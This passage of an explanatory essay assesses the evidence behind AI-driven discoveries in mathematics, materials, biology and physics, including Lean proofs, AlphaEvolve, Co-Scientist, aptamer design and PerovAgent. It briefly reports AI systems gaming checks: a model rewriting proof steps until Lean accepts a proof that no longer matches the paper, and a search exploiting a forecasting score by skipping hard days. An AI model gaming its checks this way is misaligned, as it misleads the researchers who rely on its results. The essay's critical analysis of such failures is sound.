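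Reading the statement can take a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense because a wrong definition would probably drop a group from the list and make the theorem false. But a definition that was too broad could go unnoticed, since a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

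Mathematicians who use these tools give similar warnings. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, explain that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author thinks. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers translated into Lean by AI, says that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

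Even when the Lean statement is right, Lean may not have checked the proof in the paper, because a model translating a proof can replace steps until Lean accepts the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) conclude in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The mismatch doesn't refute the theorem, because any valid proof of the right statement is enough. But a mathematician who wants to reuse an argument from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

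Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. That rules out a perfect general translator, but a person can often work out what an ambiguous sentence in a single paper means.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier release in which the model wrote a Lean certificate for every result. The October release was much larger and less complete. More than half of its manuscripts depend on people reading the proofs, and for many of the others nobody has yet systematically run the necessary tests on the code. According to the Xena post, there is no reason to think the tests would fail.

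All three withdrawals came from one sign error, so they don't show how much more reliable the manuscripts with Lean code are. That error could easily have been the only serious mistake or one of many. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes a procedure for revising papers, so readers can follow later corrections.

### Programs that score every candidate

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, use language models to write programs and a separate program to score them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's loop, which works roughly as follows:

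1. A person writes the problem as code, with a program that scores any proposed solution.
2. Language models write many candidate programs.
3. The scoring program runs each candidate and gives it a number.
4. The system keeps the candidates with the highest scores and generates new ones from them.
5. The scoring and selection repeat without supervision.

Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible on a grid with no three in a straight line. The scoring program checks every group of three points, which means 1,140 groups for an arrangement of 20. The score is the number of points, or zero if any three line up. Only a larger valid arrangement can raise the score, so it doesn't matter whether the model understood the problem. A score of 20 proves that 20 points are possible, but doesn't show whether 21 are.

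Other scores are easier to exploit. Suppose the bicycle operator scores forecasting programs by their average error on the days for which they give a forecast. A program that skips holidays and stormy days will score better without forecasting any better. A search that tries thousands of programs may well find this trick, even though a person might never think of it. The loop then builds the next generation from the winner, so the trick spreads. The operator could prevent this by counting a missing forecast as a large error.

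AlphaEvolve has helped design Google's computer chips and helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Google DeepMind treats its highest-scoring candidate materials only as leads, because someone still has to make and measure them.

A calculation can also finish without producing a usable number. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InvDesMobility*, searched for thin semiconductors in which electric charge moves easily. Each value depends on a chain of simulations and curve fits, and a bad fit still gives a number, so their system checks the whole chain before using a value to guide the search. It attempted four values for each of 516 known or predicted materials and kept 573 of the 2,064 (28%). It then screened 2.4 million generated structures, ran the full calculation on 102, and kept 86 values across 41 chemical formulas. These values are still predictions,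 and only laboratory work could show that the materials can be made and conduct as expected.

### A-Lab and the problem of identification

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory described in 2023, made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. Ding and colleagues point out that the claimed success depended on identifying the products reliably.

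Laboratories often identify a powder by X-ray diffraction, comparing how it scatters X-rays with the pattern expected for each possible compound. Two compounds with similar structures can produce nearly the same pattern, and a powder may contain several compounds. If the software identifies the target compound when a known compound would fit equally well, the laboratory will count a known material as a new one.

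A-Lab's robots did make materials, but there was a dispute about what those materials were. Adam's glutaminase experiment had a similar weakness, because the measurement fitted the expected explanation but did not rule out another.

### Hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin

Co-Scientist, another Google DeepMind system, uses many agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In 2024, the microbiologist José Penadés asked it how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. His team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade on the question and had not published its answer. Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top one was the team's own conclusion, that some of the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species.

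The team's experiments are a good check on this hypothesis because Co-Scientist had no influence on them. The match is weaker evidence of original insight, since the team's earlier publications could have contained clues. The match also covers only one question, so it gives little idea of how often the top-ranked explanation is right.

Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In new tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted cell regeneration.

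The comparison with Peltz is too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better. If two of the five drugs work, a random split into groups of two and three would put both in the group of three 30% of the time. The cell tests are better evidence about the drugs themselves, though many drugs that work on cells fail in patients. Both accounts come from Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the system's reputation.

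Ding and colleagues list Robin, a 2025 biomedical system, among the agents that have nominated real candidates with the help of laboratory experiments. A candidate is a treatment that deserves further tests but may not work.

### Three rounds of aptamer design

The Co-Scientist cases each describe a single round of testing. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, gave agents laboratory results after each of three rounds. An aptamer is a short strand of DNA or RNA that folds into a shape that binds to a target. The agents designed DNA aptamers for thrombin, a protein that helps blood clot, and myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle.

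In each round, the agents designed about 1,000 DNA strands. The laboratory made them all and mixed them with magnetic beads coated in the target protein. It then pulled out the beads and sequenced the DNA stuck to them. It also used bare beads to find strands that stick to the beads and not to the protein. Each round took about ten days and cost roughly $3 per strand.

| Round | New designs that bound thrombin | New designs that bound myoglobin | Myoglobin binders that bound only myoglobin |
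|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 167 (0%) | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 75.0% |
| 2 | 54 of 208 (26.0%) | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 19.1% |
| 3 | 131 of 311 (42.1%) | 184 of 549 (33.5%) | 72.4% |

None of the random strands that the laboratory included as controls counted as a binder in any round.

Repeated measurement was useful for myoglobin because the agents could use the second-round results to change their third-round designs. The second round included many G-quadruplexes, four-stranded folds that stick to proteins fairly indiscriminately. Of 89 binders tested against other targets, 72 also bound to at least one of those targets. An analysis agent found from the sequencing data that 97% of these unselective binders were G-quadruplexes. In the third round, the agents switched most of the designs to other shapes, and these produced 180 of the 184 new myoglobin binders.

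Software could not have replaced these measurements. Cutts and colleagues tried 12 computer-generated scores on the third round's myoglobin designs. The scores meant to predict binding to myoglobin did no better than chance. The most useful scores measured only how stably a strand folds, regardless of the protein.

The rising success rates don't prove that feedback caused all of the improvement. The first round used Co-Scientist, and the later rounds used a more specialised harness with more tools. The experiment also had no control group of agents that ran for three rounds without seeing the results. The diagnosis of the G-quadruplexes is stronger evidence for the value of feedback, because it came from the second round's data and guided the next designs.

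A binder in the table is a strand that stuck to the protein more often than chance would explain, but it may bind weakly. To measure strength, the researchers tested eight thrombin candidates one at a time. The results agreed well with the pooled measurements (a correlation of 0.90). The best candidates, which the agents had adapted from published designs, reached half their maximum binding at concentrations between 24.6 and 133 nanomolar. The entirely new designs needed more than 1,000 nanomolar, so they bound at least seven times more weakly. Most of the binders have not been tested individually, and both methods used beads, so another kind of assay would be a useful check.

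### Physics projects with fixed scores

Reed and colleagues used their software PhysKit in six physics projects. Agents proposed hypotheses and interpreted the results, while ordinary programs calculated the scores and ran the tests. A fixed score keeps the agent from redefining success, but a researcher still has to test where the result holds and connect it to independent evidence.

The projects had quite different kinds of evidence. One agent calibrated a magnetic resonance spectrometer that was not yet in working order, and the instrument reached a frequency precision of about 1 hertz. This evidence is direct because the agent worked on the real equipment. Another agent found a control sequence for quantum devices that performed more than ten times as well as published sequences, but only in simulation. A third produced a microwave component design that is ready to be made but has not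 yet been physically tested.

Two projects started from measured data. In one, an agent found a model of a light-emitting defect in boron nitride that fits the data better than published models. A better fit is a good reason to prefer the model for prediction, but another mechanism might fit equally well. In the other, an agent worked out the magnetic state of each of 2,178 tiny islands from images too blurred to show them separately. Reed and colleagues believe this is the first such reconstruction, so they had no earlier one to compare it with. In the remaining project, an agent designed a neural network that outperformed the group's published one.

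All six projects produced something the group could use, but there was no comparison with the same agents working without PhysKit, so we can't tell how much the fixed scores contributed.

### PerovAgent's design principles

*PerovAgent* describes an agent system that tests its own generalisations. Cha, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used it to search for molecules, called ligands, that bind strongly to the surface of perovskite nanocrystals, which are useful in lights and solar cells. Three agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the ligands, and a program calculated how strongly each would bind. The system evaluated 1,426 different ligands over ten separate searches.

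The agents also proposed design principles, such as "a triple bond next to the phosphorus atom strengthens binding". A program first checked each principle against ligands from the same search, but a match there is weak evidence because the agent had already seen those ligands when it proposed the principle. The agent then designed new pairs of molecules intended to differ only in the feature named in the principle, and the program calculated whether the predicted difference appeared. A separate audit checked whether the size of the molecule or the group attaching it to the surface could explain the effect instead.

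| Stage | Principles remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 35 |
| Tested on new molecules | 28 |
| Supported by the new molecules | 19 |
| Also passed the audit | 7 |
| Distinct after merging equivalent principles | 4 |

Nine of the 28 principles failed on new molecules, and the audit then rejected 12 of the remaining 19. A successful prediction therefore did not show that the agent had found the right cause. The most common principle, which appeared in nine of the ten searches, was that ligands with certain phosphorus groups bind strongly. This is true and well known, but it covers only the attaching group and doesn't help with designing the rest of the molecule.

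The test on new molecules allowed a 10% false-positive rate, so chance alone could produce up to about three supported principles in 28 tests. At a stricter 5% threshold, six of the seven principles that passed the audit still held. However, the audit was only advisory within the system, so a principle that failed it kept its "supported" label and could still influence the search.

The agents' explanations for individual changes were also less reliable than their raw accuracy suggests. They correctly predicted whether a change would strengthen or weaken binding 80% of the time, but 88% of the changes weakened it, so always predicting "weaker" would have been right more often. With strengthening and weakening changes weighted equally, the agents' accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% for always predicting "weaker". Their reasoning was informative, but not reliable enough to justify accepting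 a principle without testing it.

The triple-bond principle has the best support. Two searches tested it independently, and all ten pairs of molecules agreed with it. Cha and colleagues then examined three related molecules with density functional theory, a slower and more accurate method for calculating the energies of atoms and electrons, and got the same order. The faster method was trained on density functional theory calculations, and both used the same standard approximation for how electrons interact, so they could share an error. Making the ligands and measuring how they bind would be a more independent test.

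### How often agents get results like these

These cases show that agents can produce credible results, but not how often they do, because researchers and companies are more likely to write up successful searches than failed ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

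OpenAI disclosed more than usual about how many problems its model had been given. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release are about 9% of them. For the ten results it released earlier, there is only a remark by OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in the newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each one.

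Leaving a model's failures out of a case report does little to weaken a formally checked proof. If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve. The omitted failures matter only for predicting how the model will do on the next problem.

For a laboratory result, unreported failures also affect whether readers should believe the result itself. Suppose 100 laboratories each ask an agent for three drugs, none of which works, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one laboratory will see two or more of its drugs test positive is about 52%. If only that laboratory publishes, its report will look much like the liver fibrosis case. A reader can't rule this out from the report alone, but repeating the test on the two drugs that tested positive would soon show whether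 the results were false positives.

The aptamer and PerovAgent papers are more informative because they count the failures within each project. For example, 244 new myoglobin designs yielded only nine binders in the second round, and 35 principles were reduced to four. There is still no count of similar projects that went unpublished. Laboratories could supply one by registering an agent's project before the first experiment, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.
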